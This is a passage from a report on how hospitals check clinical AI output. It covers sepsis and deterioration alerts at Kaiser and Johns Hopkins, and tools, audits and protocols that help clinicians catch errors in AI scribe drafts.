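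*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the rollout at the 19 hospitals that joined after the pilot, which started the program one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers calculated scores retrospectively for every patient, including those treated before their hospital joined. This let them compare patients who reached the alert threshold while the program was running with patients who reached it when the program was not running.

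The study covered 548,838 hospitalizations of 326,816 patients. The patient reached the threshold in 43,949 of these hospitalizations, 15,487 with the program on and 28,462 with it off.

| Outcome | Program off | Program on | Adjusted relative effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 20.4% | 15.8% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.9% | 17.7% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
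| Alive, home and not readmitted at 30 days | 62.5% | 66.3% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |

After adjustment for age, illness, hospital and the general trend over time, mortality among patients who reached the threshold was 3.8 percentage points lower with the program on. If the program caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for about every 26 of these patients. Patients who never reached the threshold did no worse, which is some reassurance that the rapid-response nurses weren't neglecting them.

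A strength of the design is that patients counted as "on" or "off" according to the hospital and the date, regardless of what any clinician did. A patient whose alert the remote nurse closed still counted as "on". Unadjusted mortality after an alert was also lower at all 19 hospitals once they had joined, although some had been running the program for only a few weeks.

The Kaiser study was not a randomized trial. Only the first three hospitals joined in random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the rest. The analysis treated missing follow-up as a good outcome, which could make results at the hospitals that joined last look slightly better than they were. Kaiser's patients are mostly insured and belong to an unusually well-coordinated system, and Escobar acknowledges that many hospitals could not afford a remote team like the one Kaiser shares across 21 sites.

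To understand how the program might have worked, Escobar's team looked for changes in vital-sign checks, treatments and care directives, but found no clinically significant differences. They also could not tell exactly when clinicians acted after an alert or what they did. They therefore can't rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture saved the lives.

### Confirming or dismissing at Johns Hopkins

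The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) screens patients for sepsis at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. It flags a patient with an icon in the clinician's list and doesn't interrupt anyone. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows the reasons for the alert and the state of any sepsis treatment, and lets the clinician enter whether the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can review the alert first and pass it on if there are signs of a new infection or confusion. Doctors don't have to answer, but *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians answered 89% of 31,591 alerts, and 73% within three hours.

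The mortality study followed 590,736 patients. Its main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Every patient in the comparison had an alert. The groups differed in how the clinician responded, which depended on the patient, so the result isn't clear evidence that prompt review helps. For example, a woman of 75 has a fever, low blood pressure and an infected leg wound. Her doctor confirms the alert in five minutes and would probably have treated her just as quickly without it. The next alert is for a man of 45 with failing kidneys, severe heart disease and no fever. His doctor attributes the alert to his heart disease and dismisses it. If he dies and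 she lives, the doctors' responses to the alerts explain very little of the difference.

The Hopkins team's own data suggest that this matters. Whether doctors answered an alert within three hours depended more on the doctor than on the patient. Doctors in the emergency department and those who had recently used the system were each about 22% more likely to answer. Patient characteristics made little difference, except that doctors were more likely to answer for people over 70. But when doctors did answer, they dismissed more true alerts if patients lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in general. Severely ill people die more often, so they could raise mortality in the unconfirmed group even if confirming an alert did nothing. The adjustment for severity should remove some of this bias, but it can use only what is in the record.

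A fairer test compares patients whose doctors answered the alert promptly, whatever the answer, with patients whose doctors didn't. Among patients with sepsis, a prompt answer was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.1 hours sooner. The difference was 1.9 hours when doctors promptly confirmed sepsis, but that figure is partly circular because a doctor who confirms sepsis has more or less decided to give antibiotics. The 1.1-hour difference could also reflect quieter shifts or more attentive doctors. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers earn money from licensing the system.

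### What the randomized trials add

The largest recent trial, published in April 2025, tested a system called CONCERN. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, and CONCERN's model turns the timing and frequency of those checks into an hourly score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The whole care team can see the score, which appears as green, yellow or red.

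NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Peter Liu, writing for the website JournalFeed, gives the adjusted hazard ratio as 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78).

This is better evidence than the Kaiser, COMPOSER or TREWS studies provide, but it's for a shared display, not for a named person who accepts or rejects an alert. The score also starts from a human judgment, since a nurse is already worried.

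Other trials have been smaller or less encouraging:

- *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A flag in the record plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of the hospital (24.1 against 22.5 of the first 28).
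- In a Thai hospital, according to the same review, a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who had antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.
- An older trial that Escobar's team cites as more rigorous than their own study either showed clinicians a deterioration alert or withheld it. Stays were shorter with the alert, but intensive care admissions and deaths did not change.
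- Amusa and colleagues list a 2024 trial in which wards adopted a digital warning score in turn. It found no change in intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the human check. Kaiser introduced a model, a remote nurse, a free rapid-response nurse, more palliative care and new training in one program. The pharmacist trial combined a flag with a second professional. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 such studies and found a 19% lower risk of death, but that figure also combines the effects of the score, the reviewer and the response. To measure what the reviewer contributes, a hospital would have to hold the other two constant. It could, for example, send a random half of its alerts through the remote nurse and the other half directly to the rapid-response team.

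Until someone does that, the choice has to rest on workload and common sense. COMPOSER's nurses had fewer than two alerts a month each, while Duke's had hundreds a day between them, so the number of alerts may matter more than who receives them. If alerts are rare, the bedside nurse is the obvious reviewer. If there are too many for bedside nurses to review and the hospital can't raise the threshold, a remote nurse can filter them, as long as somebody on site is free to respond. Hospitals can add a confirm-or-dismiss step to either arrangement, which is worth having because it shows which alerts nobody answered.

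### What the reviewer should check

An alert gives a reason to look at a patient. The reviewer then has four things to find out.

1. **Are the inputs right?** A blood pressure of 62/30 in a man who is eating lunch probably means a loose cuff. Repeat any reading that looks wrong, and check when staff took the blood tests and whether they belong to this patient. Some software helps: Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe how COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the data look erroneous.
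2. **Is someone already treating this?** COMPOSER stays silent once staff have started the standard set of sepsis treatments. Where the software doesn't do that, the reviewer should look for recent cultures, antibiotics and fluids. Finding them isn't enough to close the alert, because the patient may be getting worse on the wrong antibiotic.
3. **Does the patient look ill, and could something else explain it?** Pain, bleeding or a missed dose of a heart drug can all produce a fast pulse. Some of these are emergencies too, so "not sepsis" should never be the end of the assessment.
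4. **What does the patient want?** Kaiser doesn't score patients who have chosen comfort care only, but it does score those with do-not-resuscitate orders, who may still want antibiotics or even intensive care. Someone has to read the directive and, if it is old or vague, ask.

The fourth check can change what counts as a successful alert. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs directly to its rapid-response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, while do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 to 135. At Kaiser, patients who reached the threshold while the program was on were less likely to die without a palliative care referral. A patient who dies at home after a conversation about end-of-life care still adds to the mortality figures,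 though the alert may have worked as intended.

A remote nurse can handle the second check and parts of the first and fourth from the chart. The third needs someone in the room, so a remote reviewer who is unsure should pass the alert on. The hospital should put this in writing, because otherwise a nurse who worries about bothering the ward may close the alert.

### Time limits, and who takes over

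The time limit for responding to an alert should depend on how much warning the model gives. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses have three hours to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document it, and AHRQ reports that they comply more than 90% of the time. Three hours is reasonable for a model that predicts 12 hours ahead, but far too long for one like COMPOSER, which predicts four hours ahead. However, a very short limit encourages clinicians to click through the alert without thinking, and the FDA already doubts that they can properly review time-critical recommendations.

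A deadline also needs a second person to take over the alert if the first doesn't answer in time. At Johns Hopkins, about 8,600 alerts had no answer after three hours, and clinicians were less likely to answer promptly when their unit had had many alerts in the previous day. Unanswered alerts therefore tend to accumulate when the first reviewer is least able to deal with them, and reminding the same person again won't help much.

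Here is one possible protocol for a sepsis alert on a ward. The times are assumptions that a hospital would have to test against its own staffing.

| Time since alert | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | Bedside nurse | Repeats the vital signs, makes the four checks and records an answer |
| 15 minutes, no answer | Charge nurse | Sees the patient or sends another nurse |
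| Within 30 minutes, if the nurse is worried | Ward doctor | Examines the patient and records a decision |
| 45 minutes, no decision | Rapid-response nurse | Assesses the patient and calls the senior doctor |

If a nurse doesn't answer an alert, the software should page the next person automatically, since a nurse who is too busy to answer is also too busy to find a replacement. Each role needs a named person on the rota for every shift. Staff should not use the table for patients who look very ill or whose nurse is worried despite a low score.

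Follow-up can be missed at shift changes. Suppose an alert arrives at 6:50 p.m. and the day nurse, who leaves at 7:00, answers "will notify the doctor". COMPOSER then sends no more alerts about that patient for 12 hours. If the nurse forgets to call, the night nurse has no reason to ask, because the software has already recorded a response. An alert should count as answered only when the doctor records a decision.

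### Dismissed true alerts and false alarms acted on

A reviewer can confirm an alert for a patient who doesn't have sepsis or dismiss one for a patient who does, and the counts from TREWS can be used to estimate how often each happens. Clinicians answered alerts for 28,243 patients over the two years. The Hopkins team later applied fixed criteria to the records to identify which patients had sepsis.

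| Clinician's answer | Sepsis by the later criteria | No sepsis by the later criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

About 27% of the alerts that clinicians answered were true, compared with 51% of those they confirmed. Clinicians dismissed roughly three-quarters of the false alerts, but also 29% of the true ones.

Neither error rate is exact. Some patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed may have developed sepsis only later, in which case the dismissal was right at the time. But these criteria, like Sepsis-3, can miss sepsis that nobody recognized, so the 15,400 may include such patients. Some of the 5,256 had real infections that needed treatment but did not meet the definition.

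Dismissals of true alerts were more common for younger patients, for those without typical symptoms, and between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., so a second look is sensible in these cases. At San Diego, answering "no infection suspected" also silenced the alert for eight hours. Boussina and colleagues estimated that, all else being equal, an 80-year-old man with sepsis would wait 14.5 hours from arrival to antibiotics after that answer and 7.7 hours after "will notify MD immediately". Silencing the alert does nothing to shorten the delay, but the answer may not have caused it, since patients who looked well would have waited longer anyway.

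A clinician who dismisses an alert should record a reason and a time to recheck the patient, such as "fast pulse from pain, recheck in one hour after morphine". The hospital should record dismissed alerts separately from those nobody answered. At Kaiser, where nurses review alerts remotely, ward staff don't see the scores, so if the remote nurse wrongly closes an alert, nobody at the bedside knows there was one. A second remote nurse could review a sample of closed alerts while the patients are still in the hospital.

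False alarms that staff act on are harder to notice because the patient usually recovers and nobody asks whether the treatment was necessary. If one COMPOSER alert in five was right, at least 80 of the roughly 130 promised calls to doctors each month concerned patients without sepsis. Some of those patients were no doubt ill with something else. Others may have had antibiotics they didn't need, which can cause allergic reactions, gut infections and drug resistance. Boussina and colleagues did not study what happened to these patients, and the Hopkins team said it had no good way to measure overprescribing.

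Responding in stages can limit this harm. Repeating the vital signs takes a few minutes and is harmless, and a lactate test is only slightly more burdensome. A doctor who is still unsure can order cultures and set a time to decide about antibiotics, unless the patient is in shock or getting worse quickly. Anyone who starts antibiotics because of an alert should write down when a doctor will review them, because the decision to stop them two days later usually falls to someone who never saw the alert.

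## Tools and rules that help reviewers find errors

Physicians caught 25% to 35% of the planted errors in drafted messages, and asking reviewers to try harder probably won't help much. A hospital can change what reviewers see, make them answer questions before sign-off, or have software or a second person check the output. Researchers have tested two of these aids in randomized trials using written diagnostic cases. The evidence on AI scribes' drafts is more limited, and some of it comes from people who sell the product.

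| Aid | Kind of evidence | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals | Randomized trial with written cases | Do they also make people reject good advice? |
| Forming a view first | Randomized trial with written cases | Does it protect against wrong advice? |
| Automated checkers | Tests on labeled statements and on notes with known gaps | Do doctors act on the flags? |
| Links to the source | Usability ratings from a study with vendor staff, and a small laboratory study | Do reviewers catch more errors? |
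| Training | A vendor's argument, and a trial in which faulty advice misled trained physicians | What kind of training works? |
| Required confirmation, shorter drafts, a second checker | Indirect, from related tasks | How large is the benefit for AI notes? |

### Confidence signals

After their first trial showed that wrong advice could mislead trained physicians, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases.

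The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a *nudge*, a cue meant to steer people's attention without restricting their choices. The nudge consisted of a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

To produce the rating, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each scored their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average score fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

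Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The 7.6-point figure averages all six cases, so it doesn't give the effect on wrong and on right advice separately. If the nudge changed nothing in the three sound cases, it must have added about 15 points in the three faulty ones. If it subtracted 5 points in the sound cases because physicians rejected good advice, it must have added about 20 in the faulty ones.

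The difference matters because real advice is wrong less than half the time. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is faulty, and the nudge raises physicians' scores by 20 points on that one but lowers them by 5 points on each of the other 19. Physicians would then score almost 4 points lower on average with the nudge. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare results by signal color. A hospital should ask how results differ between right and wrong advice before it copies the design.

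The trial also can't show which half of the nudge helped, since everyone in the treatment group saw both. Planted errors may be unusually easy for the rating models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, GPT-5.1, which supplies a third of the rating, may well treat it as correct.

A scribe could show a similar light beside each line of a note if the rating models had the transcript. The threshold for green would need to be chosen carefully. Under the trial's rule, a single rating of 99% turns the light orange, and a doctor who sees orange beside nearly every line will soon stop looking at it.

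Explanations are a less promising signal than ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that showing the reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

### Links from the note to its source

According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. This is the best argument for links that let a doctor click a sentence in a note and see the words it came from.

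Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested links from sentences in AI summaries to the source notes, using invented patients' records. Clicking a sentence opened the original note beside the summary, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried the interface gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The researchers, some of whom were from the vendor, Abstractive Health, did not measure whether participants found more errors.

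The software's links call for caution because it chose them by similarity, and similar sentences can contradict each other. It converted each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, picked the source sentence with the closest numbers, and classed the match as "verified" if the similarity was at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. "Continue lisinopril" and "stop lisinopril" are about the same drug and differ by one word, so a "verified" link could lead to the opposite instruction, and the doctor would find out only by clicking it.

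Physicians may not often open the references in an AI summary. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models to Support Chart Review* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. When they had the summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Their accuracy was about the same with the summary as without it (86.7% with, 88.1% without), and so was their time (9.5 minutes with, 10.3 without). They valued the references, which were at the bottom of the page, but asked to see the sources by hovering instead. Because these summaries were mostly reliable, the study provides little evidence about what happens when a summary is wrong.

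Claims about time saved also need scrutiny. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that checking the 28 claims in a typical AI answer about a rare disease takes 70 minutes by hand, and that traceable citations cut this by 50% to 64%, which would still leave 25 to 35 minutes. The claims came from medical literature, which takes longer to search than the transcript of one visit.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a design that puts a chart next to the text describing it, so that the reviewer can spot a mismatch at a glance. Clinicians still had to verify everything, however accurate the AI was.

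The transcript linked to a note can itself be wrong. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described errors in the names of less common drugs, including chemotherapy infusions, and blamed accents and unclear audio. If the software transcribes a drug name incorrectly, the same wrong name will appear in both the note and the transcript. The link should therefore also play the relevant few seconds of audio, which requires the hospital to keep the recording until sign-off.

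### Required confirmation of high-risk fields

Links depend on the doctor deciding to click. A required confirmation doesn't, because the doctor can't sign until they have answered it.

Hospitals already use prompts like this for other purposes. *Rationale and protocol for a cluster randomized pragmatic clinical trial* describes one for cancer patients who smoke. The prompt covers the order screen until the clinician either accepts a referral for tobacco treatment or opts out and gives a reason. Because it is meant to get clinicians to act, even a good result wouldn't show that a similar prompt helps them catch errors in notes.

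The wording of a compulsory question probably matters more than the requirement to answer it. "Confirm lisinopril 10 mg?" is easy to click through without checking. If the software instead asks "What did you decide about lisinopril?" with no answer selected, the doctor has to answer from memory, and the software can then compare that answer with the draft.

Hospitals also have to limit the number of these questions. Five per note would mean 100 a day for a doctor with 20 visits, who might start ignoring them, as Duke's nurses ignored most alerts. The obvious topics to ask about are drugs started, stopped or changed, their doses, and allergies, since errors there are common and dangerous.

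### One medication line in three designs

In another version of the earlier example, the doctor tells the man with heart failure to stop lisinopril, start losartan 50 mg a day and, because losartan can raise potassium, stop his potassium tablets. The draft reads: "Continue lisinopril 10 mg daily. Start losartan 15 mg daily."

The line has three errors from different stages of the software. Speech recognition transcribed "fifty" as "fifteen". The language model then changed "stop" to "continue" and left out the potassium tablets.

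| Error | Plain text | Transcript link | Required confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue lisinopril" | The doctor has to remember stopping it | Exposed if the doctor clicks, because the transcript has "stop" | Exposed when the doctor selects "stopped" and the draft disagrees |
| "Losartan 15 mg" | The doctor may notice an odd dose | Hidden, because the transcript also has "fifteen"; the audio would expose it | Exposed if the doctor enters the dose, but easy to miss if they only click "confirm" |
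| Potassium tablets missing | Nothing on the screen prompts the doctor | Hidden, unless the doctor happens to read on past the linked words | Exposed only if the form asks about potassium |

The last row depends on where the form gets its list of drugs. If the list comes from the draft, it will omit any drug the draft omits, but if it comes from the medication list in the EHR, it will include potassium with an empty box beside it. That form would be long for a patient on 12 drugs, so the software could show the whole list but require answers only for drugs that somebody mentioned in the visit.

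Confirmation exposes the most errors here, but it takes the doctor time at every visit, even when the draft is perfect. A link takes no time until someone uses it, so it suits the rest of the note.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If people tend to drift toward the first answer they see, it seems sensible to have clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate* (2026), tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4, now an old model. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own answer. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's.

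Physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point gap could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This result counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who relied on it usually scored higher. An independent first answer should help when the AI's advice is faulty, but the trial included no deliberately faulty advice. Seeing the AI's analysis did lower physicians' scores on those decisions in 8% of cases.

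In the trial, the AI also evidently drew on the physician's diagnoses, although it was instructed to analyze cases independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them first, and 3% of the time when it didn't. A doctor may mistake this agreement for a second opinion. Having the software produce and store its analysis before it receives the clinician's would prevent this.

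For a visit note, the equivalent is for the doctor to write down two or three key facts before opening the draft. Everett and colleagues' result neither supports nor undermines this, because both sides in their trial worked from the same written case. A doctor reviewing a visit note also remembers the visit, and the scribe doesn't have that evidence.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker is a second AI model, or a second run of the same one, that compares the draft with its source. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built one that tests summaries of a hospital stay against the patient's record:

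1. A language model splits the summary into short statements that each make one claim.
2. Search software finds the entries in the record most relevant to each statement.
3. The language model reads the statement beside those entries and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", with a reason.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had intubated a patient. The checker labeled this "not supported" because nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure. A tired reader could easily miss this error, since the patient did have septic shock and a tube.

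To test the checker, clinicians labeled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each one. The checker agreed with their combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, and Fox and colleagues report 93.2% for the best configuration in the published version. Clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5% of statements.

These scores don't show that the software checks facts better than a clinician, because the 88.5% measures agreement between individual clinicians, while the checker's score measures agreement with a majority verdict, which removes much of the individual error. A checker can also score well overall but miss many of the unsupported statements, because they are rare. In the example above, 27 of the 30 statements were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 90% of the time. A buyer should ask what share of unsupported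 statements the checker caught. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) provides the labeled statements to approved researchers, so vendors can run the test themselves.

A tool that checks an AI scribe's notes needs the visit transcript as well as the patient's record. A symptom the patient mentioned for the first time today won't be in the record, and a false diagnosis that someone copied into it last year will look well supported.

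### Finding what the draft leaves out

Chung's method starts from the statements in the text, so it can't detect missing facts. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tried to fix this. They prompted the model to check for completeness as well as accuracy, had it give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, combined its answers from eight runs, and used software to rewrite the instructions. None of these changes produced a usable detector. With yes-or-no answers, for instance, the models that checked for completeness flagged about 40% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of complete notes.

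Detection of omissions improved when a series of small closed questions replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" One model lists the important facts from the transcript alone. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks the note for each remaining fact, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A version that costs less to run combines the listing and checking in one long instruction and lets the model reason. The table compares both versions on the same notes, with one fact removed from each note.

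| | Fact-by-fact checker | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes with a missing fact | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flagged notes whose missing fact was critical | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flagged complete notes by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag gives the doctor | The missing fact, its importance and a quote from the transcript | A score |

Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact, and the list accounted for only about a third. Averaging those verdicts into one score lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% using the average, with the same number of false alarms.

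Errors were harder to detect in real notes. On drafts from commercial scribes, the single instruction flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which the audit had found no errors. A stricter cutoff reduced these rates to 32.2% and 5.2%.

Suppose 15 of every 100 drafts have a serious omission, about the share in the Fox audit. The original cutoff would flag 13 of those 15, along with about 38 other notes. The stricter cutoff would flag five and miss ten, and it would also flag four other notes. Some of these other notes probably have omissions that the audit's strict standard didn't count. Even so, a hospital has to set the cutoff using its own scribe's notes and weigh the workload, much as it would for a sepsis alert.

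Both versions usually missed the error when a fact was missing from one section of the note but still appeared in another. Of 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact checker flagged none and the single-instruction version flagged four. The fact-by-fact checker is also poor at detecting invented content, since adding a false statement doesn't remove any true ones. A hospital that uses it needs another checker to verify what the note does contain.

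Software can try to fill the gap instead of flagging it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a system that maps the concepts in the transcript, compares them with the draft and has the scribe's model add what is missing. The doctor types less but has more AI text to read, and the additions can also be wrong.

The larger danger is in the unflagged notes. With the stricter cutoff, 91 of the 100 drafts would have no flag, and ten of those would have a serious omission. If the screen shows a green tick on all 91, doctors may reasonably think the software has cleared them, so it is safer to show only the flags.

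### Shorter drafts

Halving a typical 444-word draft would cut the reading time to about 55 seconds, which fits within a 90-second check.

Some data from Chung and colleagues suggest that the form of the text matters as well as its length. Clinicians agreed more often about single-claim statements than about whole sentences from the same text (88.5% against 84.7% for AI summaries, 73.3% against 66.6% for human ones). Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and splitting a sentence may produce more easy claims. Still, "Stopped lisinopril (cough)" is easier to check than a sentence that covers three drugs and a blood test.

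Shortening notes can also cause the omissions that reviewers find hardest to see. The safest words to cut are stock phrases and repetitions of the same fact. Before switching to a shorter template, a hospital could list the important facts in 20 or 30 transcripts and count how many appear in the long and short versions of the notes.

### Training

The case for training comes partly from vendors. In *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored feature in Healthcare Today, Tim Cooper argues that a clinician's careful reading is the safety control for AI scribes and that almost nobody has learned to do it. Cooper is a general practitioner and a clinical director at Heidi, which sells a scribe, and he declares this interest. The argument is convenient for vendors because it attributes errors in signed notes to clinicians' skills.

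Training alone has a poor record so far. In the first Qazi trial, faulty advice misled the physicians despite their 20-hour course. Everyone in the nudge trial had also been trained, yet the nudge still improved their scores, so a change to the screen could prevent errors that remained after training.

It isn't even clear what a course should teach. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, found that the documents all make clinician verification the central safeguard but define it differently. Some treat it as part of being the note's author, others as a matter of record quality or professional discipline. Together, they still don't establish whether a doctor should open the transcript.

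Practice on realistic cases seems more useful than more lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. A hospital could give practicing doctors drafts from its own AI scribe that contain known errors, then show each doctor which errors they missed. The hospital would need to replace the examples when the vendor updates the model, because doctors trained to look for the old errors may overlook new ones.

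### A second human checker

If two people each catch 30% of serious errors independently, together they catch 51%. At the rate of serious errors in the Davis drafts, that would leave 26 faulty notes per 1,000, compared with 37 after one reviewer. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a plausible wrong dose is likely to get past both, and each may read less carefully knowing the other will check.

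The clinicians who labeled Chung's data spent 1,618 hours on the task, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, one person would need more than an hour to check a note with 30 statements. Checking against the transcript of a short visit should be much quicker than searching an intensive care record, but few clinics would have time to do it for every note.

Two checkers will also disagree. When at least one of the three clinicians judged a statement unsupported, pairs of them agreed only about a third of the time. That rate is expected if one clinician objects and the other two accept the statement, since only one of the three pairs then agrees. A second checker can therefore be valuable because the two object to different things, but someone has to decide who is right. For a visit note, that should be the doctor who was in the room, after looking at the transcript again.

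A second reviewer is most practical for a narrow check. A pharmacist could compare the drugs, doses and allergies in selected notes with the transcript and the orders, starting with patients on drugs such as warfarin or insulin, where a small dosing error is dangerous. The pharmacist should review the original draft before seeing the doctor's edits, and only then compare the two, because the doctor's signature would be another reason to assume the dose is right.

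## Measuring whether the checkpoint works

After adding any aid to its checkpoint, a hospital needs to know whether reviewers catch more errors. It can't tell from EHR logs alone, because they don't record which errors the AI outputs contained.

The table gives a possible monitoring plan. The intervals in the last column are suggestions.

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
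| Notes signed unedited | Notes signed with no change, divided by all AI-drafted notes signed | Whether the draft was right or nobody read it | Monthly |
| Time to signature | Hours from visit to signature, and seconds the draft was open | A doctor who left the draft open during a phone call looks careful | Monthly |
| Words changed | Words added, deleted or replaced, divided by words in the signed note | Correcting one wrong drug counts for less than rewriting a greeting | Monthly |
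| Alert response rate | Alerts answered within the time limit, divided by all alerts | Whether anyone examined the patient | Weekly |
| Alert dismissal rate | Alerts dismissed, divided by alerts answered | Whether the dismissals were right | Weekly |
| Errors in signed notes | Notes with a serious error, divided by notes that an independent auditor checked | How many errors the reviewers removed | Quarterly |
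| Catch rate on planted errors | Planted errors that reviewers fixed, divided by all planted errors | How reviewers behave on an ordinary day | Twice a year, and after major updates |

### Reading the routine numbers

Time logs are useful mainly for spotting notes that nobody read, since a doctor can't get through a typical draft in 20 seconds.

A hospital should also ask how its vendor calculates the percentage of words changed. According to Taylor, the vendor at Davis divided the number of edits by the length of the finished note. Taken literally, that formula gives 300% for a doctor who cuts a 400-word draft to 100 words. Editing also varies by specialty. The median at Davis was 8% in family practice and 34% in otolaryngology, so comparing doctors with their own earlier figures is fairer than comparing them with a hospital average.

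Taylor recommends tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes over time. If the share signed unedited rises from 15% to 35% in six months, either the drafts have improved or doctors have stopped reading them. An auditor can check 100 unedited notes from before the rise and 100 from after it. If serious errors are more common in the later notes, doctors are probably signing drafts they would once have corrected.

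Dismissal rates are easy to misread. If one alert in five is right, a perfect reviewer dismisses 80% of alerts, and a target of "under 50% dismissed" would push nurses to confirm false alarms. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins dismissed about 29% of true alerts, which could not have been detected from the response rate or the dismissal rate. Finding missed cases requires looking up what happened to a sample of patients whose alerts were dismissed, and to patients with sepsis who never set off an alert.

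### Auditing signed notes

An auditor can count the errors left in a signed note by comparing it with the recording. To calculate a catch rate, they also need the original draft, so the hospital has to keep all three until the audit. The auditor shouldn't work for the vendor or for whoever bought the product.

Suppose an auditor checks 400 notes. Twenty of the drafts had a serious error, and 12 of those errors remain after sign-off. The residual error rate is 12 out of 400, or 3%, and the catch rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Because the catch rate is based on only 20 errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%. The hospital therefore knows fairly well how many of its signed notes contain a serious error, but has only a rough estimate of the share of errors its reviewers catch. The auditor should separately count errors that doctors introduced while editing.

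Auditors need the same written instructions every time, since changing them from strict to lenient more than tripled the share of notes marked faulty in the Fox audit. They should also apply those instructions to notes that doctors wrote without a scribe, preferably from before the launch. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether a 3% rate of faulty notes is better or worse than the rate it had before.

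### Planting errors in a test copy

Planted errors give a more precise catch rate because the tester decides how many there are. They should never go into live records, because a fake dose may reach a pharmacist, a registry or another AI tool before the tester removes it, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

1. **Set up invented patients in a test copy of the EHR.** Confirm that it can't send prescriptions, messages, bills or pages to real people.
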